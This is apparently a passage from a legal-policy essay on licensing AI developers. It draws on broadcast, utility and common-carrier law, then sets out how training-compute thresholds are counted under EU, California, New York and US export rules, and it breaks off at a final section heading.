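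Read literally, the radio test also covers garage-door openers. Since 1938, however, the FCC has let people use low-power devices without individual licenses if the signal stays below a published limit. Wi-Fi routers rely on the same kind of exemption. The test would otherwise have covered far too much, and the limit made it workable because manufacturers could measure whether their devices complied.

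The Supreme Court considered the loose grant standard in *NBC v. United States* (1943). The FCC had found that 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with national networks, and that their contracts often stopped them from carrying another network's programs. It announced that it would refuse to license stations with such contracts. The networks sued, arguing that the FCC could consider only technical matters such as interference. If "public interest" meant more than that, they argued, Congress had handed over its lawmaking power without real instructions.

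Frankfurter, writing for a five-to-two majority, rejected both arguments. There were fewer frequencies than applicants, so somebody had to choose, and technical criteria could not decide between two applicants with sound equipment and enough money. He thought the standard was as concrete as the subject allowed, because the agency had to read it in light of the Act's purpose and the nature of radio. When the networks also claimed that the rules violated free speech, Frankfurter answered that radio, unlike other ways of speaking, was not open to everyone, and that refusing a license on public-interest grounds was therefore not censorship.

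Justice Frank Murphy dissented, joined by Owen Roberts, who had written *Nebbia*. The Act required licenses for stations but not for networks, and Murphy objected that the FCC was using its power over stations to regulate the networks' business. The problem he identified applies to licensing generally, because an agency with a precise scope test and a vague standard for granting licenses can reach companies outside the scope test by setting conditions for the companies inside it.

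The vagueness caused other problems. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that the phrase had no definite meaning and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had kept it from acquiring one. In 1993 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's preference for owners who would manage their stations themselves, one of its main criteria for choosing between applicants, because the agency had never shown that the preference produced better stations. But these disputes were about who should get a license, and it was clear without years of litigation that a radio station needed one.

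### How vague a delegation can be

Litigants still make the nondelegation argument that the networks lost in 1943. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate, and the U.S. Supreme Court asks whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court applied this test to a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund at a rate that the FCC sets every quarter. For the first quarter of 2022, the rate was 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. The challengers argued that the contributions were a tax and that Congress had to set a numerical cap on them.

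The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that a standard in words can limit an agency strictly, while a numerical cap can be so high that it leaves the agency with almost unlimited power. The statute required the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for the subsidies, which ruled out collecting more. It also described who should benefit and required that subsidized services be essential, affordable and already in wide use.

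The old radio phrase also appears in this statute, in a clause that lets the FCC add principles "necessary and appropriate for the protection of the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The challengers argued that this clause let the agency rewrite its own powers. Kagan answered that any added principle must be consistent with the rest of the statute, so the clause could not loosen the other conditions. This is a fairly narrow defense of the phrase, because it relies mostly on the more specific provisions around it.

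The Court also repeated that Congress must give an agency more guidance when its power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a technical matter, such as the definition of a country grain elevator. A law that let an agency license AI developers "in the public interest", without further detail, would probably be closer to the economy-wide case. *NBC* suggests that such a law could survive, but radio's limited frequencies gave that standard a context that AI lacks. Three justices already want stricter limits on delegation, at least for taxes. A drafter would be safer listing the harms that the agency should consider.

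### Eight factors for a gas cooperative

Utility statutes define whom they cover by reference to the public. In the late 1940s, a group of farmers in Pinal County, Arizona, pumped irrigation water using natural gas from the local utility. They formed a cooperative, Serv-Yu, to buy gas directly from the interstate pipeline that ran past their land. The state's Corporation Commission insisted that Serv-Yu first obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity, and Serv-Yu asked the courts to declare that it didn't need one. Serv-Yu's secretary agreed in testimony that the cooperative's only purpose was to eliminate the existing utility.

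The Arizona constitution made every non-municipal corporation that furnished gas for light, fuel or power a "public service corporation". Judges had long assumed that such a business must also be public in some sense, and the Serv-Yu cooperative sold gas only to its members. In *Natural Gas Service Co. v. Serv-Yu Cooperative* (1950), Justice Stanford held in January that Serv-Yu was covered, relying mainly on what its articles and by-laws allowed it to do. Anyone who paid the fee and agreed to buy gas could join. On rehearing in May, Chief Justice La Prade kept the result but conceded that the articles alone were not enough. He listed eight considerations, which courts in other states later adopted as a test.

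La Prade did not assign weights to the eight factors. Several come from the cases before 1934, including dedication to a public use, monopoly, and trade in a commodity in which the public has an interest. Others look at what the company actually does, what its articles authorize, and whether it accepts nearly every customer. The seventh is a caution that a company does not escape regulation just because it sells under private contracts and reserves the right to turn people away. The eighth is competition with a regulated utility, so both monopolizing a territory and competing with the company that has the monopoly count towards being a utility.

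La Prade had a good reason for avoiding a simpler test. Serv-Yu argued that a business is a utility only if the public has a right to demand its service. La Prade, quoting a Wyoming court, replied that this was circular, since the public has that right only if the business is a utility. Selling only to members could not be a complete defense either, because a cooperative could then sign up every consumer in the state and remain private. In an earlier Colorado case, a trucker named Davis had hauled freight for more than 90 percent of the shippers in his territory but called himself a private contractor because he worked for an association he had organized. The eight factors let a court look past such arrangements, so the test does well on stability. The Arizona Supreme Court (1972) confirmed that a company serving a restricted group can be a public service corporation if the group is a sizable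 part of the public.

### Solar panels in Dubuque

The factors produced a much less certain answer for rooftop solar. Eagle Point Solar proposed to install, own and maintain panels on a city-owned building in Dubuque, Iowa. The city would buy all their output at a price per kilowatt-hour that rose 3 percent a year. The panels would sit on the customer's side of the meter, and the building would take the rest of its power from the grid. Iowa gives each electric utility an exclusive territory, so if Eagle Point was a "public utility", the deal was illegal.

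Iowa's statute defined a public utility as a business that furnishes electricity "to the public for compensation". In 1968 the Iowa Supreme Court read this to require enough sales to the public to "clothe the operation with a public interest", and cited the eight *Serv-Yu* factors. The Iowa Utilities Board later ruled that a company that sells electricity by the kilowatt-hour is a utility, and defended this as a test that people could understand. A trial court disagreed with the board and applied the eight factors, as did the state supreme court in *SZ Enterprises, LLC d/b/a Eagle Point Solar v. Iowa Utilities Board* (Appel, 2014).

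| *Serv-Yu* factor | The Iowa court's finding |
|---|---|
| What the company actually does | Sells power or finances panels, depending on the description; an arm's-length deal with little potential for abuse |
| Dedication to public use | None; the panels are no more public than insulation |
| Articles and purposes | Inconclusive |
| Commodity of public interest | Not indispensable, because the building stays on the grid |
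| Monopoly | None |
| Accepts nearly all requests | No; service depends on the roof, shade and the customer's needs |
| Private contracts not always decisive | Individual, customized contracts point away from utility status |
| Competition with a regulated utility | Possible, but no evidence of serious harm |

Justice Brent Appel found the last factor the hardest. If solar companies sign up the most profitable customers, the regulated utility may have to recover its fixed costs from everybody else. He admitted that this argument had considerable appeal, but the record did not show how large the effect would be. He described weighing the factors as a practical judgment about whether the transaction "cries out for public regulation", and concluded that Eagle Point was not a utility.

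The court objected that the board's kilowatt-hour rule would make a university engineering class a utility if the students built some panels and sold the power to a nearby farm. The court also found the rule easy to avoid. The board did not regulate a company that leased a customer the same panels to produce the same electricity, and by the time of the decision Eagle Point and Dubuque had already changed their contract to a lease. The board's rule therefore passes the agreement and foresight checks but fails on stability. The court's approach is harder to evade but gives a company much less warning.

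Justice Edward Mansfield, joined by one colleague, thought the court should not weigh the eight factors itself. The statutory definition was largely circular, because it defined "public utility" in terms of the "public", and the factors amounted to asking whether the company sold enough electricity to affect the public interest. If that is a practical judgment, he argued, the agency that regulates electricity should make it. He objected that the majority relied on its own research into energy markets. He also cited an exemption for anyone who supplies five or fewer customers with power produced mainly for that person's own use. Eagle Point planned to serve more customers than that and was not producing for itself, so Mansfield inferred that the legislature meant to cover it.

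Mansfield's approach would have given companies one body to ask whether the statute covered them, and Eagle Point had asked the board for a ruling before building anything. That would help companies know where they stood in advance, but it would not make the statute's wording any clearer. Florida's supreme court, reading a similar statute, had upheld the state commission's view that selling power to a single customer was selling "to the public". Under Mansfield's rule, the answer would depend on which agency a company dealt with, and perhaps on who sat on it that year.

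### Common carriers and broadband

American communications policy shows how much an agency's view of which businesses are common carriers can change. A common carrier, such as a railroad or a telephone company, transports people, goods or messages for the public. It must generally serve everyone on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. The Communications Act's definition is circular, describing a common carrier as a person "engaged as a common carrier for hire". Courts have therefore used an older test, which is whether a business holds itself out as willing to serve everyone. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that a company is not a common carrier if it decides case by case whether to deal with a customer and on what terms.

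The weakness of this test is that the company largely controls the result. In 2017 two judges who had upheld net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, explained that the rules would not bind a provider that openly offered customers a filtered selection of websites. La Prade had refused to make holding out decisive in *Serv-Yu* for much the same reason. But the test respects a company's choice about what kind of business to run, and a company that advertises to everyone should expect a court to treat it as serving everyone.

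Most of the dispute over internet access has been about two definitions that Congress added in 1996. A "telecommunications service" sends information the user chooses, unchanged, between points the user specifies, and its provider is a common carrier. An "information service" offers a capability for tasks such as generating, storing, processing or retrieving information, and its provider is not a common carrier. A broadband connection carries data unchanged, but providers also bundle it with functions such as looking up website addresses, and customers use it to retrieve information.

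In 2002 the FCC classified cable broadband as an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 2005 because the statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. The FCC reversed the classification in 2015, restored it in an order adopted in December 2017, and reversed it again in 2024. Appeals courts upheld the contradictory classifications of 2015 and 2017. The reversals tracked control of the White House much more closely than any change in how the networks worked.

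In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Sixth Circuit then interpreted the 1996 definitions itself and held on January 2, 2025, that broadband providers offer only an information service. This brings some stability, since a future FCC can no longer reverse the classification simply by preferring another reading. Reaching that stability took more than two decades, and companies had to invest in the meantime without knowing which rules would apply.

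### Ohio's case against Google Search

Ohio tried to apply common carriage to a business less like a railroad. In 2021 its attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google and asked a state court to declare Google Search both a public utility and a common carrier. Yost objected that Google favored its own products in search results. According to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*, the complaint cited a study in which about 65 percent of searches ended without the user clicking through to another company. Google disputed the study's method, partly because many people only want a fact, such as an exchange rate.

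Jones Day (2025), the law firm that represented Google, reports that the utility claim failed early. A judge refused to dismiss the carrier claim in 2022, but he ruled for Google in August 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. He found that the company did not transport people or property and used its own judgment in choosing results. A state appeals court affirmed that ruling on June 8, 2026. Ohio law generally treats a carrier as a company that moves passengers or products for a fee and is open to the public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Beats Ohio's Attempt to Strictly Regulate Search Function* (2026).

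*Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the appeals court's reasoning at length. The court reasoned that a common carrier delivers other people's material, whereas Google creates its results pages by ranking and filtering material from its own index. A user's query does travel to Google much as a caller's words travel over a telephone line, but Ohio's complaint was about the results Google sends back. The court accepted that Google had enormous influence over the flow of information but held that its size did not make it a carrier.

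The court also saw no workable remedy. Courts in carrier cases traditionally ask whether a rate is reasonable, but people pay nothing to search. A nondiscrimination order would instead have to govern the content and ranking of search results, which the court considered a regulation of speech. It left any broader response to the legislature. Goldman, a law professor who has opposed such lawsuits for years, agrees with the outcome but doubts that a legislature could do much better, since a statute that dictated search results would face the same First Amendment objection.

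### Proposals to treat AI providers as utilities

Some scholars want to apply this body of law to AI, mainly out of concern about economic power. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman divide the industry into layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They argue that the lower layers tend towards concentration because entry is expensive, and that a company that controls one layer can favor its own products in the next. The remedies they draw from utility law include duties to serve customers without discrimination and rules that keep a supplier from competing with businesses that depend on it. Price regulation is also part of utility law.

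Their scope test would depend on a company's position in the industry. A company that sells cloud computing or access to a foundation model would be covered because others have to build on what it sells. A company's layer of the industry is often easy to identify, although Google works in every layer. How concentrated a layer is can be harder to judge, and raises the same questions about markets as Justice Stone's account of weakened competition.

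K. Sabeel Rahman, a law professor, offered more general criteria in 2018 in work on internet platforms. He would look for services that are cheapest to provide on a large scale, that many other activities depend on, and whose users are vulnerable to exploitation because they have few alternatives. Frontier developers seem to meet the criterion of scale, since training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Whether they meet the other two depends on how easily a business can switch from, say, OpenAI's models to Anthropic's or Google's. Switching looks fairly easy now for many uses, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model might find it slow and expensive. Rahman's criteria explain better than "affected with a public interest" why a business might need regulating, but officials would probably still disagree about many of the same cases.

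Critics of utility regulation reply that it suits services that change slowly. In 2012 Adam Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued against treating social media companies as utilities, saying that such regulation discourages innovation and tends to protect incumbents from new rivals. The exclusive territory in the Dubuque case illustrates his concern about incumbents. The criticism is strongest against price controls and limits on entry. A rule that a cloud company must offer rival AI developers the same terms as its own AI division could help new entrants, though someone would have to decide which customers are similar enough to deserve the same terms.

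The Ohio ruling would only partly help AI companies. Many of them charge for subscriptions or by the amount of text a model processes, so a regulator would have a rate to review. But a chatbot composes its answer, so it is even further than a search engine from carrying someone else's message. The 1996 Act also lists "generating" information among the capabilities that define an information service. A duty to sell access on equal terms seems easier to defend than a duty about what the model must say, because it doesn't regulate the output.

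A duty to serve all comers is also in some tension with safety, because it makes it harder for a developer to refuse customers who seem likely to misuse a model. Most licensing proposals would call for such refusals. Supporters of the duty can answer that carriers have long been allowed to refuse dangerous cargo, and that the duty forbids only unreasonable discrimination. That is a fair answer, but a regulator or a court would then have to review refusals, and a developer might hesitate to turn away doubtful customers.

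The larger problem is that utility tests are poorly suited to a license aimed at dangerous capabilities, because they are designed to identify companies that others depend on. They could cover the dominant seller of a harmless model and miss a small laboratory that has trained a dangerous one but has no customers yet.

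## Counting training compute against a legal threshold

A training compute threshold can cover that small laboratory before it has any customers, because it depends on the amount of computation used to train the model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to the total number of operations in training, so even a slow computer would exceed it if it ran for long enough.

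President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 transparency act uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. Unlike these measures, US export controls require licenses, and they have used their own compute thresholds.

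To apply a compute threshold, a developer has to decide which computations to count for the model, estimate each one, and compare the total with the threshold. Leaving aside how well compute predicts danger, most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to count.

### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the model's design. During training, a computer feeds the model text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters takes about four more. This gives the usual formula:

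training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens.

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

The compute for the main training run is 9 × 10^25, which is 10 percent below a 10^26 threshold. But developers usually refine a model after the main run, a step called post-training. If that step takes another 20 percent of the main run's compute, or 1.8 × 10^25, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

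Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these "active" parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Counting all the parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the threshold.

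The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a developer runs 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rating of an Nvidia H100. At full speed, the chips would do 2.49 × 10^26 operations. At 40 percent utilization the total is 9.95 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and at 42 percent it is 1.05 × 10^26, just above it.

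The developer can't know its utilization to within two percentage points before the run starts, but it can track total compute as the run proceeds. At 42 percent utilization, it could stay below 10^26 by stopping after 86 days, probably with little loss in the model's performance. A developer whose plans already bring it close to the threshold can therefore easily avoid a license if it wants to.

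The two methods can give different totals for the same training run. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, so the chips perform operations that the first formula leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in 2024 that developers exclude these recomputations. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that such exclusions let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. They would count all the operations the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero. A statute could use either convention but would need to specify which.

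Some error will remain under any convention. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) lets providers choose how to estimate training compute if, in their best judgment, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, a provider that estimates 7.7 × 10^24 could be above the EU's threshold, and one that estimates 1.4 × 10^25 could be below it. If a 10^26 threshold allowed the same margin, every total in the two examples above could fall on either side of it.

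Under a licensing law, a developer that wrongly believed it was below the compute threshold could have trained a model illegally. The statute could address this by treating the developer's documented estimate as decisive until its records show that it has crossed the threshold. The developer would then have to pause training and apply for a license.

### The main run, refinement and synthetic data

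California's act counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected data, for example to make the model follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that led to good results.

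California's clause lists kinds of training, while the EU has a broader description based on an activity's purpose. A recital to the AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles, includes "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model has written.

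Casper and his co-authors go further. Their first principle is to count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute used to prepare data and to train versions of the model that were later discarded. The table shows how these differences could affect the count for one invented project.

| Activity | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of the final model | 7.0 | 7.0 |
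| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| An earlier run that the developer abandoned | 1.5 | 10.3 |

California's clause clearly covers the first two rows, for a total of 8 × 10^25. The EU's wording also covers the synthetic data. The developer's work is the same in each case, but only the broadest rule, which includes the abandoned run, puts the project over a threshold of 10^26.

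Excluding all post-training compute from the count would encourage developers to avoid the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, pointed out that Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have stopped the main run just short of 10^26 operations, then continued training and called it fine-tuning.

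However, they propose counting fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15 percent of the compute used to train the original model, either at once or in total over several rounds. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1 percent, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They derive the 15 percent figure from a published scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a model's error. On their reading of that law, the smallest improvement one can confidently tell from chance is about 2 percent, which takes 14.4 percent more compute.

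This repair has an odd result near the threshold. A model with a main run of 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuning that adds 14 percent has used 1.03 × 10^26, but the proposal would count only the 9 × 10^25. California's clause would count the whole amount. The exemption also seems unnecessary for most of the people it is meant to protect, because somebody who adapts a small Llama model will not come near 10^26 under any counting method. It would mainly help those who start from a model close to the threshold, and a separate rule for second companies could do that.

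The premise that fine-tuning barely changes a model's general abilities also has exceptions. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Since then, developers of models that reason at length before answering have used much more compute for reinforcement learning.

Casper and colleagues would instead let a developer leave out of the count any work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for threats to national security. Otherwise a company close to the threshold would have a reason to do less safety work. They acknowledge that much of this work also makes a model more useful, and would require a justification that an auditor could check. That leaves some room for disagreement, but the compute involved is probably small compared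 with the main training run.

### Distilled, expanded and merged models

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can become much more capable than one would expect from its own training compute, so lawmakers have to decide how much of the teacher's compute to count toward the student's total.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example. DeepSeek reported a direct training cost of under $6 million, which they call misleadingly low because it left out the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. DeepSeek did warn in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The case is also more complicated than their account suggests, because DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3. Adding R1's total cost to V3's would therefore count the base model twice.

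Adding the teacher's full training compute creates a worse problem because it counts far too much. If a company distills a 10^26 FLOP model into one small enough to run on a phone, the phone model's count would also exceed 10^26, even if its own training took a ten-thousandth as much compute. Counting only the compute that produced the teacher's outputs can leave the total too low. A teacher with 5 × 10^11 active parameters, at two operations per parameter per token, would use only 10^24 FLOP to write 10^12 tokens of training material, or 1 percent of a 10^26 threshold.

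Pistillo and Villalobos suggest adjusting the student's compute count for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 10^25 operations could count as a 10^26 model. But the savings in two of their examples differ too much for a single multiplier to be right for both. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another model, MiniMA, used fifty times less compute than its teacher.

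The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided the conversion. It covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. This rule is easier to apply when one company trains both models, because a company that distills somebody else's model may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

Expansion raises a similar problem. A developer can add layers to a trained model and continue training it instead of training the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. At the upper end, a model that would otherwise take 10^26 operations to train would take 2.4 × 10^25. They recommend that regulators add the saved compute to the model's total.

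Such adjustments would change what the threshold measures. Two officials with the same computer logs can agree that a developer performed 4 × 10^25 operations, but they are less likely to agree on how many it would have needed using another method. For licensing, it seems better to count actual operations broadly, including those used to train the original model when a developer expands that model, and to lower the threshold if capable models still fall below it.

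A developer can also merge models, for instance by averaging the parameters of two versions. It is sensible to add the compute used to train both versions, counting any shared training once. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a base model, trains two copies of it with another 10^25 each, and merges them, for a total of 7 × 10^25. Adding the two finished models' totals would count the base model twice, giving 1.2 × 10^26 and wrongly putting the merged model over the threshold. California's clause doesn't mention merging, although "other material modifications" could plausibly include it.

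### Abandoned runs and free materials

Deciding whether to count abandoned runs is harder. A developer may train several versions and keep the best, or restart after a fault. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned runs because those runs helped the developer reach the final model. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded branches. Under California's wording, a developer that starts again from scratch can argue that the "original training run" is the one that produced the model.

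The broad rule is harder to game, but it gives a developer less warning that it will cross the threshold. A developer can plan the compute for one run fairly accurately but can't know in advance how many runs will fail. The broad rule also requires someone to judge where a project begins. Casper and colleagues concede that basic research contributes to many models and that some ambiguity is inevitable. A licensing law could reasonably count restarts and rival versions of the same model and leave out small experiments and general research.

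They also exempt models and data that a developer gets free from others, partly because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. A company could abuse this by publishing its half-finished model and then treating it as free material, so they would still count anything the same developer had released recently, for example within the six months before the new project began. Anything the developer buys would also count, and the developer could estimate the compute behind a purchased service from its price.

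### When a second company changes the model

According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations under the EU guidelines if it uses more than one-third of the compute that went into the original. A company that adapts a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without becoming a provider. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute one-third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model.

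California has no such fraction, and its definitions leave unclear whether a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a startup downloads an open model that took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^24 of its own. The clause on counting includes the original run, which brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the startup has used only a fiftieth of the threshold. Counting only the startup's own computing power seems more sensible, since otherwise a small addition could make it responsible for a frontier model. A licensing statute should state explicitly whose computing power counts.

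An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt more directly with companies that further train another developer's model. It would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune a model that was already covered. This provision would not have applied to a company that started from a model too small to be covered, even if the added training took the total past 10^26 operations.

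A fixed amount is easier for the second company to check because it doesn't depend on somebody else's records. The EU's fraction adjusts to the size of the original model, but it lets compute grow in small steps without crossing the threshold. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, the last version has used 2.2 times the original compute, and none of them has crossed the one-third threshold. Casper and colleagues would close this gap for formal partners by treating them as a single developer. Unrelated companies could still build on each other's work without any of them becoming responsible for the total.

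### Presumptions and indicators in the EU

The EU's thresholds have less legal force than California's. Under the AI Act, a model above the 10^25 threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the drafters expected providers to know before training ends that they would cross it, because providers have to reserve computing capacity in advance.

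The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding which models are general-purpose. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives it as 10^23 FLOP, combined with an ability to generate text, audio, images or video. This is an indicator rather than a definition, because a model that only transcribes speech could exceed the threshold without being general-purpose.

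The Commission had proposed 10^22 in its consultation paper earlier in 2025, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick. The tenfold change took a few months and needed no new legislation. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does. This flexibility makes errors easier to correct, but a company planning a long project can be less sure which threshold will apply when it finishes. The Commission can also amend the 10^25 threshold, through a more formal procedure called a delegated act.

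Casper and colleagues suggest that officials review thresholds and accounting standards every three or six months. That would be too frequent for a licensing regime unless each change applied only to training runs that had not yet begun. Otherwise, a 90-day run could start lawfully without a license and need one before it finished.

### Compute spent after training

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it compute for longer when it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed about a hundredfold. For mathematics and programming, they think increasing compute per answer by 100,000 to a million times can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If these estimates hold, a model trained with 10^24 operations could sometimes match one trained with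 10^26.

They recommend taking inference compute into account, but it is hard to fit into a test for a training license. The amount can vary with every question, and a customer who runs the model on its own computers decides how much to use. The developer may not know the figure before release, let alone before training. A regime that licenses deployment could set a limit for a particular service, but it would then regulate how people use the model as well as how it was made.

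Casper and colleagues partly address substitution during development by recommending separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would be enough to cover a model. Machine-written data takes a lot of compute but little money, while data from human experts takes money but almost no compute, so a developer that economizes on one may still exceed the threshold for the other. They would also require developers to give auditors an itemized account of estimates and exemptions, much as companies justify valuations in their financial accounts. Auditors could then establish whether a run happened, but they could determine whether it counts toward the model's total only if the counting rule already specifies this.

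### Licenses to export models and chips

American law has come closest to a training-compute test for a license in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule required a license, with exceptions, to send abroad the weights of closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights are a model's learned parameters, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published them. The rule did not require a license to train the model.

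The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so there is no body of decisions on disputed counts. Officials had still been willing to make a license depend on a compute total, even though a wrong count could have turned a routine transfer of files into an illegal export.

The rule that replaced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), limits computing capacity instead. It took effect on November 19, 2026. American law already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries' data centers. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are based, or whose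 ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of aggregate "total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The chip in the earlier example does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 16,000. If it works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, its TPP is still 16,000. At that rating, 750 chips reach the threshold, which agrees with a figure for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips that The Vanguard USA (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

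This limit is much lower than 10^26 FLOP, although the two units are not directly comparable. At 40 percent utilization, 750 such chips would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example have an aggregate TPP of 512 million, about 43 times the limit. The low limit suits the rule's purpose, which is to deny certain companies large amounts of computing, whether they use it to train models or to run them. A company therefore cannot avoid the limit by shifting compute from training models to running them.

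Capacity is also easier to establish than a training total. An operator can add up the chips' ratings without estimating utilization or deciding which experiments belong to which model. The remaining doubts are mostly about how the limit is worded. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's account, describes the limit as applying to what a data center provides to "a" restricted company, while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". An operator that rents 100 chips to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers would want to know whether to add them together, and whether an afternoon's rental counts the same as a year's, since TPP measures speed and not total use.

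To prevent operators from avoiding the limit by dividing chips between sites, the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether this describes them, and whether to separate the computers that serve restricted customers. The limit is a precise number, but many cloud companies connect their sites to some degree, and the rule does not specify how connected sites must be to count as linked.

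The scope also depends on what the supplier knows about its customers. According to Katten, the rule presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data center will not provide information about its customers. A chip can become subject to the requirement after delivery if the data center starts serving restricted customers above the limit. The scope test therefore has to be repeated whenever the data center's customers change, unlike a one-time count of training operations.

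WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the agency has the power to regulate rented computing at all. The agency had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority. A court could accept how compute is counted against the threshold and still hold that Congress never authorized the agency to require a license for this activity.

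The agency reviews applications under the new end-use control case by case. In January 2026 it had also moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). That change altered the standard for granting licenses but not the scope test.

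## How well a fixed compute line tracks dangerous models over time

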